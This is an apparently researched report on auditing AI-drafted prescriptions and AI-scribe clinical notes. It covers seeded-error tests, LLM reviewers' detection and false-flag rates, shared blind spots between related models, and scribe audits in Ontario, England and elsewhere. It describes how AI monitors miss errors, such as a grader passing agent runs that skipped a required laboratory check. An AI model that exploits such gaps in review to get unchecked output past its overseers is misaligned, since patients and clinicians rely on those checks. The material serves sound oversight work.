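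This calculation assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If staff seed only tenfold overdoses, the detection rate will look excellent but be a poor guide to how often reviewers notice missing kidney tests. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff looked for planted hazards while preparing an opioid. Participants found or avoided a median of six out of eight hazards, but only 55% noticed that the patient had a documented allergy. A single average can hide such gaps, so a hospital should seed several kinds of violation and report the detection rate for each.

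Seeding may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. Airport security software does the same by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. But 200 seeded errors may not be enough. Adding them to the group's 20,000 prescriptions would raise the error rate from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and the volunteers in Wolfe's experiment still missed 30% of targets when targets appeared 1% of the time. To reach a 10% error rate, the group would need 2,200 seeded errors, which would take 110 extra hours to review.

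Seeding also puts patients at risk, because a seeded prescription that a reviewer misses could reach a real pharmacy and cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. In pre-issue review, the software therefore has to stop every seeded prescription, whatever the reviewer decides. Retrospective review is safer because staff can seed copies of old records that have no connection to the pharmacy.

### Checklists and workload caps

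A checklist is most useful for missing information, because reviewers must answer questions they might not have thought to ask. For a metformin renewal, the reviewer might have to enter the date and value of the last kidney test. A box labelled "kidney function checked" is much weaker, since the reviewer can tick it without opening the results.

People often skip steps in a checklist. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. Almost half checked the dose, but fewer than 30% completed any other item. Lyell's students had clear instructions to look up drugs in the reference and still missed many errors. None of these studies tested a checklist for prescriptions drafted by AI, so a hospital that introduces one should measure how many seeded errors reviewers catch before and after.

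A workload cap limits how many prescriptions one person may review in a day. If the hospital group set the cap at 80, each reviewer would spend four hours a day, or half their time, on reviews at three minutes each. The group would need about 13 reviewers to check every prescription over 20 working days. The total review hours would stay the same.

The case for capping reviewers' workload rests more on common sense about fatigue than on the experiments, which found that time pressure had mixed effects and interruptions did no harm. A cap also doesn't address the difficulty of catching rare errors, but it does give reviewers one less reason to approve 40 prescriptions in a minute.

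### Errors in prescriptions written without AI

Supporters of AI prescribing can point out that physicians and pharmacists also make mistakes without it. In Liu and colleagues' study, senior pharmacists judged 29% of ordinary outpatient prescriptions inappropriate, mostly because the drug didn't match the recorded diagnosis. In Chanda's experiment, the AI system helped physicians correct 110 wrong answers but led them to abandon 23 right ones. Rejecting the system because of those 23 errors would have left the other 110 uncorrected.

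This is a good argument for using AI when it reduces errors overall, but it doesn't help show that no prescription violates policy. A system that makes half as many mistakes as physicians do still makes some, and its reviewers have to find them.

The results from Lyell and colleagues show roughly how good the software must be to help overall. Students missed 49.1% of errors without the software, 8.3% when it warned them correctly and 77.8% when it failed to warn them. If the software catches a share s of the unsafe orders, students would miss 8.3% × s + 77.8% × (1 − s) of them, which is below 49.1% only if s is above about 41%. This calculation assumes that students would trust bad software as much as good software, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

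If the software scored 65.6%, the average in the 2018 Leapfrog tests of hospital software, the students would miss about 32% of errors, clearly fewer than with no warnings. If it scored 46.1%, the average for advanced checks, they would miss about 46%, barely fewer than with no software.

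## Using a second AI model as the reviewer

An AI reviewer, like the one Doctronic proposed to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, is a language model that judges another system's outputs. It can read all 20,000 of the hypothetical hospital group's monthly prescriptions, including free text that a rule check can't interpret, and fatigue doesn't affect it when violations are rare. But it also makes mistakes, which a hospital has to measure as it would a pharmacist's.

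### From the case to the flag

Suppose the group's policy is to send a renewal to a clinician whenever the patient reports that another prescriber has changed the dose. A woman asks to renew her metformin and mentions that her kidney doctor told her to cut back. The AI system renews it at the old dose. A rule check finds nothing wrong, because the kidney doctor never sent a new prescription and the medication history still shows the old one.

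To review this case, software gathers the prescription, the conversation, the chart data that the AI system had at the time, and the policy in force that day. It sends them to the AI reviewer with written criteria and an instruction to answer "cannot tell" if the record lacks the necessary facts. For the criterion about dose changes, the AI reviewer returns "violation" and quotes the woman's remark. Ordinary software then checks that the quoted words appear in the conversation, since a language model can invent a quotation. A pharmacist then reads the remark in context and decides whether the renewal broke the rule.

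Hospitals use AI reviewers to check statements against the chart, score a text's quality, and test whether a decision complies with a policy. Doing one of these jobs well is only weak evidence that a reviewer can do another. A renewal note might accurately report an eGFR of 24 and be clear and well organised, but the metformin renewal it accompanies would still violate the group's policy.

### Checking statements against the chart

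In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested an AI reviewer on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Each patient had one summary written by a clinician and one by a language model. The reviewer splits a summary into statements and searches the patient's notes for up to 50 facts relevant to each one. A language model then labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. One AI-written summary stated that clinicians had put a man on a breathing machine because of worsening septic shock. The reviewer flagged the statement because the notes showed that they had put him on the machine for a procedure.

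Three clinicians labelled each of the 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours. Their majority vote became the reference answer, and additional physicians settled disagreements. On AI-written summaries, the AI reviewer's best results matched the reference for 92.7% of full sentences and 88.8% of simpler claims. Individual clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the claims. Chung and colleagues suggest that their system checks facts better than the average clinician.

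That comparison favors the AI reviewer, because agreeing with a panel's answer is easier than agreeing with another individual who also makes mistakes. If each clinician matched the panel on 94% of the simpler claims, and their mistakes were unrelated, two clinicians would agree on only about 88%. By this estimate, a typical clinician would do better than the AI reviewer on simpler claims and about equally well on full sentences.

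The study measured agreement with clinicians mostly on true statements. Clinicians agreed with each other much less about possible errors. Among simpler claims in AI-written summaries that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", agreement was 34%. Some of that drop comes from how the claims were selected, because this group excludes every claim that all three clinicians accepted. Even so, the reference answers are least certain for possible errors, which matter most to an auditor.

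VeriFact also can't find omissions, because it checks only what the text contains. This is a serious gap for AI-written notes. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that such notes left out 3.45% of the sentences in consultation transcripts. VeriFact also treats the chart as true, so an old misdiagnosis in the chart counts as support for the same misdiagnosis in a summary.

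### Scoring the quality of summaries

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) had language models score AI-written summaries of patients' earlier visits. Seven physicians had already rated the summaries for nine qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, mostly on a five-point scale. The researchers used 160 summaries for development and 40 for testing.

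The best model, GPT-o3-mini, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each evaluation took the model 22 seconds and cost about five cents, while a physician took ten minutes. The correlation is between the physicians' median score and the median of seven model runs, so a hospital would need about two and a half minutes of computing and 35 cents per summary to get the same reliability, which is still far cheaper than a physician.

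This study also measured agreement with physicians, not detection of known errors. Where GPT-o3-mini differed from the physicians, it usually gave a higher score, often by one point. If a hospital had a person check only the summaries that the AI scored below 3 for accuracy, some that physicians would have scored 2 could go unchecked.

In another project, AI scores for hospital discharge summaries closely matched clinicians' ratings overall but were less accurate for the section on medication changes, which a prescription auditor would depend on heavily. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* suggests several reasons, including varied writing styles and inconsistent scoring by the more than 20 clinicians involved.

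### Finding medication problems and unsafe actions

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system on the records of 277 real patients in north-west England. An experienced clinician judged that 206 of the patients had a medication problem that needed action. The AI system flagged all 206, along with 12 of the other 71.

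The AI system was much worse at identifying what was wrong and what to do about it. Its output was fully correct for only 130 patients (46.9%). Factual errors, such as listing the wrong ingredients for a heart drug, made up 14% of its failures. More often it misjudged the context. One woman took ramipril as a 2.5 mg tablet and a 1.25 mg tablet because no single tablet contains her dose of 3.75 mg, and the AI system recommended stopping one as a duplicate.

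The perfect detection rate may be too high, because the clinician saw the AI system's output while judging each case and could have missed the same problems. Normand and colleagues estimated this effect by running the system ten times per patient. A repeat run flagged about 37% of the patients that the original run had passed. Given this much variation, they expected the system to agree with the clinician on about 88% of patients, but it agreed on 95.7%. They attribute at least that difference to the clinician seeing the output.

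*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem by planting errors in records of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps such as looking up results and placing orders. A majority vote of AI reviewers detected 87% of the planted errors, a rule-based checker detected 71%, and the two together detected 97%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would have detected about 96%, so they seem to have missed mostly different errors.

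A standard grader, also included in the test, accepted all 38 runs in which the researchers had made the agent skip a laboratory check. The same fault occurred naturally in nine of 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted. In these nine, the agent was right to place no order but never retrieved the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. A prescription can also be right by luck, so an AI reviewer needs the log of steps as well as the final order.

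False flags were a bigger problem in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026). The AI reviewer flagged 44% of 120 answers as unsafe, while a majority of the physician panel judged only 6.7% unsafe. The reviewer caught all of the unsafe answers, but only 15% of its flags were correct. In a further set chosen to include more unsafe answers, it caught seven of eight. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from about 47% to nearly 100%.

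| Study | Task | Main result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Checking statements against the chart | 88.8–92.7% match on AI-written summaries | Agreement with a clinician panel |
| Croxford and colleagues | Scoring summaries | Correlation of 0.818 | Agreement with seven physicians |
| Normand and colleagues | Finding medication problems | Flagged 206 of 206 patients with problems and 12 of 71 without | Agreement with a clinician who saw the AI's output |
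| *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* | Finding faults in agents' actions | 87% detected by majority vote | Detection of known errors |
| *Judge-dependent safety gains* | Finding unsafe answers | 15% of flags correct; seven of eight unsafe answers caught | Agreement with physicians |

None of these studies tested an AI reviewer on a hospital's real AI-written prescriptions. Few AI reviewers of any kind are in routine clinical use. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 49 studies described a system in production, and 13 used no human experts to validate the AI reviewer. Newer models would probably do better than those in the 2025 studies, but a hospital can't know its own AI reviewer's detection rate without testing it.

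### Four hundred false flags

Suppose the hospital group's AI reviewer detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant prescriptions. Of the month's 20 violations, it finds 18 and misses two. It also flags 2% of the 19,980 compliant prescriptions, or about 400. Only 18 of the about 418 flags, or about 4%, are real violations.

Pharmacists can read all the flags in about 21 hours at three minutes each, whereas reading every prescription would take 1,000 hours. They will encounter a violation about once every 70 minutes instead of once every 50 hours, which should make them less likely to stop looking carefully.

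Pharmacists can still dismiss a correct flag. If they recognise 60% of the violations they read, they will confirm about 11 of the 18. Pharmacists who read all 20,000 prescriptions with the same detection rate would find 12, so using the AI reviewer saves 979 hours but finds about one fewer violation. The pharmacists may do better than 60% when the flag quotes the relevant evidence, but they may do worse after dismissing 20 false flags in a row.

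The workload depends mostly on the false-flag rate. The table keeps the detection rate at 90%.

| Compliant prescriptions flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Hours to read all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 15% | 6 |
| 2% | 400 | 4% | 21 |
| 10% | 1,998 | 0.9% | 101 |
| 17% | 3,397 | 0.5% | 171 |
| 40% | 7,992 | 0.2% | 401 |

The 17% row matches the rate in the NHS study, and the 40% row matches the study in which only 15% of flags were correct. Both studies used harder cases than ordinary renewals, so the group might see fewer false flags, but 2% is still an ambitious target. The false-flag rate determines how many pharmacists the group will need, so a vendor that reports only a 90% detection rate hasn't given the group enough information to plan staffing.

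### Coverage, speed and consistency

If human reviewers read a random 10% of prescriptions and catch 60% of the violations in them, they will find about one of the month's 20 violations. With the AI reviewer's flags, they would find about 11 and spend 21 hours instead of 100. They would also be far more likely to notice a fault that affects only a few patients, such as a missing kidney warning for one rarely used tablet.

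AI reviewers take about 22 seconds per case, which is fast enough to check prescriptions before they are issued, and most patients would barely notice the delay. The 400 false flags would hold up about 13 compliant prescriptions a day until a pharmacist read them. Reviewing every prescription once would cost about $1,000 a month at five cents each, although a prescription with a long chart could cost more to review than one of Croxford's summaries.

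AI reviewers can also find errors that people have missed. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes a workflow that used Gemini and GPT models to check recently published cancer guidelines. The workflow found a median of 16.5 formal errors per document and flagged content problems that human reviewers had overlooked, including mathematically invalid scoring formulas. The models were better at criticising guidelines than at writing them.

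AI reviewers, like human ones, seem to be more consistent on narrower questions. Normand and colleagues used a separate AI reviewer to compare their system's outputs with reference answers based on the clinician's assessments. When they repeated this scoring, the results barely changed for 83.5% of patients. The original system's results varied about five times as much on its open-ended task of finding any medication problem.

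Clinicians disagree with each other, so some disagreement between an AI reviewer and a clinician is to be expected. Li and colleagues report that on MedHELM, a collection of medical tests for language models, a panel of AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, while clinicians had a correlation of 0.43 with each other. An AI reviewer that disagrees with one pharmacist may therefore be no less reliable than a second pharmacist.

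### Why staff must also read unflagged cases

If pharmacists read only the flags, they will know that 18 were correct but not how many violations the AI reviewer missed. Those 18 could be 90% of the violations if there were 20 in total, or 9% if there were 200.

*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* describes a chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease. An AI reviewer rated 1,803 of its 2,035 conversations good, 224 partly adequate and eight inadequate. Human experts examined flagged conversations and those with negative feedback, and confirmed five critical events. To estimate how many problems the AI reviewer had missed, two clinicians also shared the review of a random sample of 100 conversations it had considered adequate. A sample of this size can reveal a common failure, but even if all 100 were fine, about 50 of the 1,803 could still have problems.

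At the hospital group, the AI reviewer passes 19,582 prescriptions, including two violations. If pharmacists read a random 1,000 of these, they have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the two violations. If the AI reviewer had missed 200 violations, the sample would contain about ten. A sample with no violations would rule out that many misses, but there could still be 57 violations among the unflagged prescriptions.

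### Correcting the AI reviewer's count

An AI reviewer's count of errors can be far too high or too low, but human labels on a random sample can correct it. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), an AI reviewer checked whether computer-generated medical text contained particular sensitive diagnoses. In a sample of 300 texts, it reported a diagnosis in 51. A human annotator who couldn't see its answers rejected 19 of these and found none that it had missed, which lowered the rate from 17% to 10.7%.

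To correct the rate for a larger collection, staff add the difference they found in the sample:

corrected rate = AI rate in all cases + (human rate in the sample − AI rate in the sample)

If the same AI reviewer reported a diagnosis in 18% of 20,000 similar texts, the corrected rate would be 18% + (10.7% − 17%), or about 11.7%. The margin of error at 95% confidence would be about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 from the 300 human labels alone. Staff would need about 480 human labels to get the same precision without the AI reviewer.

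The sample can also show where the AI reviewer goes wrong. In 15 of the 19 false reports, the reviewer had cited only symptoms as evidence of the diagnosis. Staff could use a pattern like this to rewrite the reviewer's instructions, or send every verdict that cites only symptoms to a person.

When violations are very rare, this formula can make the estimate worse. A random sample of 2,000 of the hospital group's prescriptions would contain about 40 false flags and two violations. The number of false flags would vary by chance, and scaling up to 20,000 would multiply that variation by ten. The typical error in the group's monthly count would be about 60 violations, compared with 13 if staff used only the human labels.

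A better method is to have pharmacists read all 418 flagged prescriptions and a random 1,000 of the others. As in a stratified sample, each violation among the flagged prescriptions counts once, and each one in the random sample counts about 20 times. The 1,418 reviews take pharmacists about 71 hours. The typical error in the monthly count is about six violations, compared with 16 if all 1,418 prescriptions were picked at random. Pharmacists would have to read about 7,000 prescriptions in a simple random sample to reduce the error to six.

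Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so the corrected count will still be too low if pharmacists dismiss real violations.

### When both models make the same mistake

Suppose ten of the group's 20 violations happened because the prescribing model learned an outdated kidney limit for one drug. An AI reviewer built on the same model may have learned the same limit. If it catches only one of those ten violations and nine of the other ten, its real detection rate is 50%. A test with seeded errors could still show 90% if nobody seeded an error involving that drug. Staff should therefore also test the AI reviewer on mistakes that the prescribing system has actually made.

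Li and colleagues warn that when two models share training data and design, high agreement may reflect "shared ignorance" instead of accuracy. Of the 49 studies they reviewed, 36 used AI reviewers from the GPT family, and only two tested whether an AI reviewer favoured text from its own family. Their argument is plausible, but they didn't measure how often related models make the same clinical mistake.

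The direct evidence is mixed. When Croxford and colleagues tested for favouritism, GPT-4o judged its own summaries more strictly than another company's model judged them. But a model can mark its own style harshly and still miss its own factual errors. Adding copies of one model is also not equivalent to adding independent reviewers. In another experiment, the researchers had several copies of GPT-o3-mini discuss each summary before agreeing on scores. For one summary, two copies gave the organisation 5 out of 5, and the group settled on 5. The physicians' median was 3, the same score GPT-o3-mini gave when working alone. Across all the summaries, discussion lowered the correlation with physicians' scores from 0.818 to 0.768.

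VeriFact used the same language model to write the summaries and to check them. Its good results show that this can work when the reviewer has the patient's notes to compare with the text. But VeriFact had no second model for comparison, so its results can't show how many errors the reviewer missed because the same model had written the summaries.

Two unrelated models, like two physicians, can also make the same mistake if they receive the same incomplete record. The AI reviewer should read the chart and the written policy directly instead of relying on the prescribing system's summary or on a kidney-function limit it learned in training.

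Li and colleagues recommend choosing an AI reviewer from a different model family and, for higher-risk uses, a panel from several families. Hospitals can test each candidate on cases with known answers and add another family only if it catches errors that the others miss. Models from different companies probably learn from much of the same public text, so they may make the same mistakes. Adding a rule check may help more than adding another model, since an AI reviewer and a rule check together caught 97% of the planted faults.

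### How instructions change the verdict

The models that found errors in cancer guidelines did so only when explicitly told to audit. When asked to update a guideline, they tended to repeat existing mistakes, including an invalid clinical trial number from a published paper. If the hospital group asks one model to both summarise and check a renewal, the model may summarise it well but miss errors in the prescription.

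Changes to the reviewer's instructions can make results worse even when they look helpful. In Croxford's study, GPT-o3-mini did best when its instructions included five worked examples, but *Artificial Authority* notes that examples reduced GPT-4o's performance. Croxford and colleagues also warn against naming a criterion "implausible" and then giving the highest score to the most plausible text, because the name contradicts the scale.

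A reviewer model's settings can matter as much as the wording of its prompt. Normand and colleagues ran the same model at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much intermediate text the model generates before answering. The model found about 48% of the reference problems at low effort, 57% at medium and 62% at high. But the share of its reported problems that were correct fell from 69% at medium effort to 62% at high, and its overall score was best at medium.

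Li and colleagues propose simple tests for this kind of instability. Staff can present the same information in a different order or use a different scoring scale, and check that the results barely change. Li and colleagues suggest a limit of 5% variation in scores, but acknowledge that nobody has validated it for clinical work. For a yes-or-no policy check, the group could count how many verdicts change when it reorders the patient's laboratory results or rewords a criterion without altering its meaning.

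*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that hospitals track the AI reviewer's version and revalidate it periodically, and warns that good performance at one hospital may not carry over to another. As with a rule check, the group should rerun its test cases after every change to the reviewer, including edits to its instructions.

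## What audits of AI-written notes and messages have found

Prescription reviewers, whether people or AI models, mostly assume that the patient's chart is accurate. Auditors of AI-written notes check the chart itself by comparing each note with what people said and did during the consultation. In many clinics, software called an ambient scribe now listens to the consultation and drafts the note.

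The best reference for auditing an AI-written visit note is a recording of the visit, or a transcript if there is no recording. An AI summary of a hospital stay is checked against the older notes in the chart, and a drafted message against the patient's question and the chart. Errors in drafted messages are easy to miss. In Biro's experiment, physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts.

### How a note can be wrong

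Suppose a woman with diabetes sees her doctor about nausea. The doctor first tells her to stay on 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day, then lowers the dose to 500 mg. She mentions that her sister is on dialysis and that ibuprofen makes her wheeze. The AI scribe's draft could go wrong in several ways.

| Error | What the note states | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Kidney blood test ordered" | Nobody mentioned a test |
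| Omission | Nothing about ibuprofen | She said that it makes her wheeze |
| Misattribution | "Patient is on dialysis" | Her sister is |
| Reversal | "Denies nausea" | Nausea was the reason for the visit |
| Outdated statement | "Metformin 1,000 mg twice a day" | The doctor corrected the dose to 500 mg |
| Misheard word | "Metronidazole", an antibiotic | He said "metformin" |

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, lists several of these as predictable faults, including words credited to the wrong speaker and statements that remain in the note after being corrected.

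Auditors have to decide how much interpretation to allow. If a doctor tells a patient that her sugar is too high and the note reads "poorly controlled diabetes", a strict auditor would count that as an invention, but most physicians would not. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict labelling conflates medical inference with fabrication. This is partly why published rates of invented content are hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6%.

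### From a wrong note to a wrong prescription

If the doctor signs the note with the outdated dose, it becomes part of the woman's chart. Three months later, an AI system that reads the chart renews metformin at 1,000 mg twice a day. Her kidney test is recent, the dose matches the note, and both a rule check and a pharmacist approve the renewal. Only the recording shows that the doctor had halved the dose. Leaving out the remark about ibuprofen is just as dangerous, because an allergy check then gives no warning.

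*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested an AI scribe that used video and audio from simulated interviews about patients' medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or about 2%. Eight of the errors were in drug names, eight in strengths or forms and two in directions. It recorded a prostate medicine containing dutasteride as one containing solifenacin, a bladder drug, and recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

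A hospital can catch some of these errors by using software to compare the drugs and doses in every note with the orders from the same visit, which the doctor usually enters separately. If a note lists 1,000 mg and the order is for 500 mg, the note needs correcting, and nobody has to listen to the recording to find the mismatch. This check fails when the doctor wrote no new order, or when the scribe's software also drafted the order from the same mistaken text.

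### Nearly 13,000 sentences checked against transcripts

Asgari and colleagues conducted one of the most detailed audits of AI-written notes. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultation transcripts, mostly from a public collection of mock primary care visits. In 17 of the experiments, GPT-4 turned the transcripts into notes, with different instructions or a different sequence of steps each time. In the other, clinicians wrote the notes.

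Fifty doctors labelled the notes, earning £5 per note. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript. They looked in the transcript for evidence of each sentence in the note, and in the note for each clinically relevant sentence in the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

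| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of inventions) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The notes contained nine omissions for every invention. The ratio between the two percentages is only a little over two to one because they have different denominators. As Asgari and colleagues stress, an individual invention is more likely to be major than an individual omission. But major omissions still outnumbered major inventions by more than three to one, so an audit that checks only for invented content would miss most of the major errors.

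Of the 191 inventions, 82 were plain fabrications, 56 reversed a fact, 33 mixed up unrelated topics and 20 made up a cause. Major inventions were most common in the plan, the part of the note that lists drugs, tests and follow-up. Reversals worried the researchers most because a later reader cannot tell which version is right.

The researchers then graded the major errors the way a manufacturer grades the hazards of a medical device, by combining how often an error happened with how badly it could hurt someone. The harm scale runs from a minor injury or inconvenience to several deaths. The frequency scale is less convincing because its lowest category covers errors in fewer than 1% of notes, but each experiment had 25 notes, so an error in one note is already a rate of 4%.

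### How instructions changed the error rate

The choice of instructions had a large effect, as this selection of experiments shows. Each row covers 25 notes.

| Instructions to the model | Major inventions | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured template | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised template with detailed style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Extract a list of facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
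| Fill in fixed fields, first version | At most 4 | 61 | 130 |
| Fill in fixed fields, final version | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The revised template required the model to record important negatives such as "no fever", to list each drug with its dose, frequency and purpose, and to write "unknown" when the transcript lacked a fact. It also removed a warning that "every decision you take is life or death". Because so many things changed at once, the experiment can't show which changes helped.

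Extracting the facts first made the notes much worse, and that experiment alone produced 54 of the study's 191 inventions. The overall rate of 1.47% is an average across good and bad designs, including one set of human-written notes, so it doesn't describe any product that a hospital could buy.

Some of the improvements may be due to luck. If two sets of instructions were equally good and produced five major inventions between them, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur more than a third of the time. The fall from 61 major omissions to none is far too large to be luck, but finding no major omissions in 25 notes is still consistent with up to 11% of notes having one. The researchers also refined the instructions using mock visits, which may not resemble real visits with noisy children and patients who have several complaints.

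All the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that sells this kind of software. They published their instructions, so others can repeat the work. Their comparison with clinicians was fairly even-handed, since the human-written notes had slightly more made-up statements than the AI-written ones but fewer omissions.

### Ontario's test of 20 approved scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had chosen AI scribes for its doctors. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, had sent each bidder the same two simulated recordings. The bidders ran their software and returned the notes, and medical professionals from two provincial health bodies compared the notes with the recordings. The auditor reviewed the evaluators' comments and did not run a new test.

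Notes from all 20 approved vendors' systems had errors. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy, a blood test or a finding of "no masses". Seventeen missed details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of these missed them in both.

These figures are shares of systems, not of notes. If each vendor returned two notes, between 12 and 24 of the 40 notes had the wrong drug. The recordings may have included a drug name unusually hard to hear, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a scribe would get a drug wrong in an ordinary clinic. The conditions also favoured the vendors, because nobody watched the software run. A vendor could have processed a recording several times and sent the best result, although each attested that its notes were unedited.

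The more serious finding is that accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. There was no minimum mark for accuracy, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still won approval. *If AI scribes were the test run*, an article by physicians in Healthy Debate, argues that the press focused too much on invented content and too little on the agency's reliance on unverified statements from vendors, particularly about data security.

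Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, bias and security more weight. It agreed to set minimum scores in future, to consider live demonstrations, and to find out whether scribes can require doctors to confirm that they have read each note. HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, said the errors arose during testing and not in appointments. That is correct, but the province went on to approve the vendors whose scribes made them. Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* reports that about 5,000 Ontario physicians use scribes and that officials know of no harm to patients. Few such harms would come to light unless someone checked notes against real visits.

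The Auditor General held up England as an example because its health service had told hospitals to use only scribes registered as medical devices. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 scribes are in use there and none is regulated as a medical device. The patients' organisation Healthwatch England found that scribes were getting drugs and diagnoses wrong there too.

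### Notes from real clinics

Studies of real visits are scarcer. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in California. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes, and physicians rated 356 of the drafts. They looked for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, invented content and bias, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected.

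More than 80% of the 356 rated notes had no significant errors, but a small number had errors that could have caused serious harm. If these notes were typical, up to about 1,500 of the pilot's notes had a significant error before the physician edited them. The pilot ran in July and August 2024, and AI scribes have probably improved since then. The pilot is useful mainly for its method, because a rating form of this kind is short enough to use in a working clinic.

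Comparisons with human-written notes have had opposite results. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a study of 18 pairs of outpatient notes, the AI notes scored higher overall (37.1 out of 40, against 34.6 for the human notes). *ai scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes* describes a 2026 experiment in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same five recorded visits, and blinded raters preferred the human notes every time. The most likely explanation is that the outpatient clinicians wrote their notes during a working day, while those in the experiment could concentrate on a recording.

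The outpatient study also shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on an overall quality score. The AI notes scored higher on thoroughness and organisation but slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 out of 5, against 4.83). In an overall score, good organisation can offset a wrong dose, even though the wrong dose is a more serious fault than untidiness.

### Penda Health's review of 5,666 visits

Some audits use notes to judge the care recorded in them. The largest recent example is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study of the AI Consult tool at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. The tool, built on GPT-4o, reads what the clinician enters during a visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice, and red for a problem that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in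 each clinic.

The researchers randomly sampled 5,666 of the study's nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. Clinicians with the tool made 12.7% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors.

The published figures imply that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. These rates are too unreliable to take literally. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and their kappa for treatment errors was only 0.22. At these error rates, they agreed on whether there was an error in roughly 61% of visits, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The panel had received training, worked examples and regular help sessions, so more careful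 preparation may not reduce the disagreement.

The comparison between the two groups is more trustworthy than either group's rate alone. The raters didn't know which group a visit belonged to, so their inconsistency affected both groups alike and, if anything, probably made the difference look smaller. A hospital could use the same design to compare two versions of its software even when its reviewers disagree about individual cases.

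However, the raters saw only the documentation. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, so some of the improvement may be in what they recorded rather than what they did. Patients' own reports showed no significant difference, but only about 38% answered the follow-up call. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, selected the raters and provided several of the authors.

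Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving drugs that the raters thought inappropriate (7.9%) than after receiving only appropriate ones (12.3%). Patients may be content with an antibiotic they don't need, so relying on complaints may miss inappropriate prescriptions.

### A workable audit of hospital notes

Suppose clinicians at the hypothetical hospital group also sign 10,000 AI-written notes a month. A random sample of 200 is too small to reveal much about rare prescribing violations, but it can reveal much more about errors in notes. If 20% of drafts have a significant error, the sample will contain about 40 such drafts, and the estimated error rate will be accurate to within about six percentage points.

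Staff should draw the sample from the list of visits, so it includes drafts that a clinician threw away. They can add more visits in which the doctor changed a drug or used an interpreter. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that, in simulated visits, one scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into the note and another carried 12. An auditor checking visits with an interpreter needs to understand the patient's language, because the note may match the interpreter's English perfectly even where the interpreter made an error.

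The reviewer compares the recording with the note in both directions, as Asgari's doctors did. Looking for omissions takes longer, because the transcripts in Asgari's study averaged 110 sentences and the notes only 29. If each reviewer spends 20 minutes per note, two would need about 133 hours in total for 200 notes. To save time, the second reviewer could check only a random quarter of the notes, plus those with a possible major error, which AI scoring could help identify.

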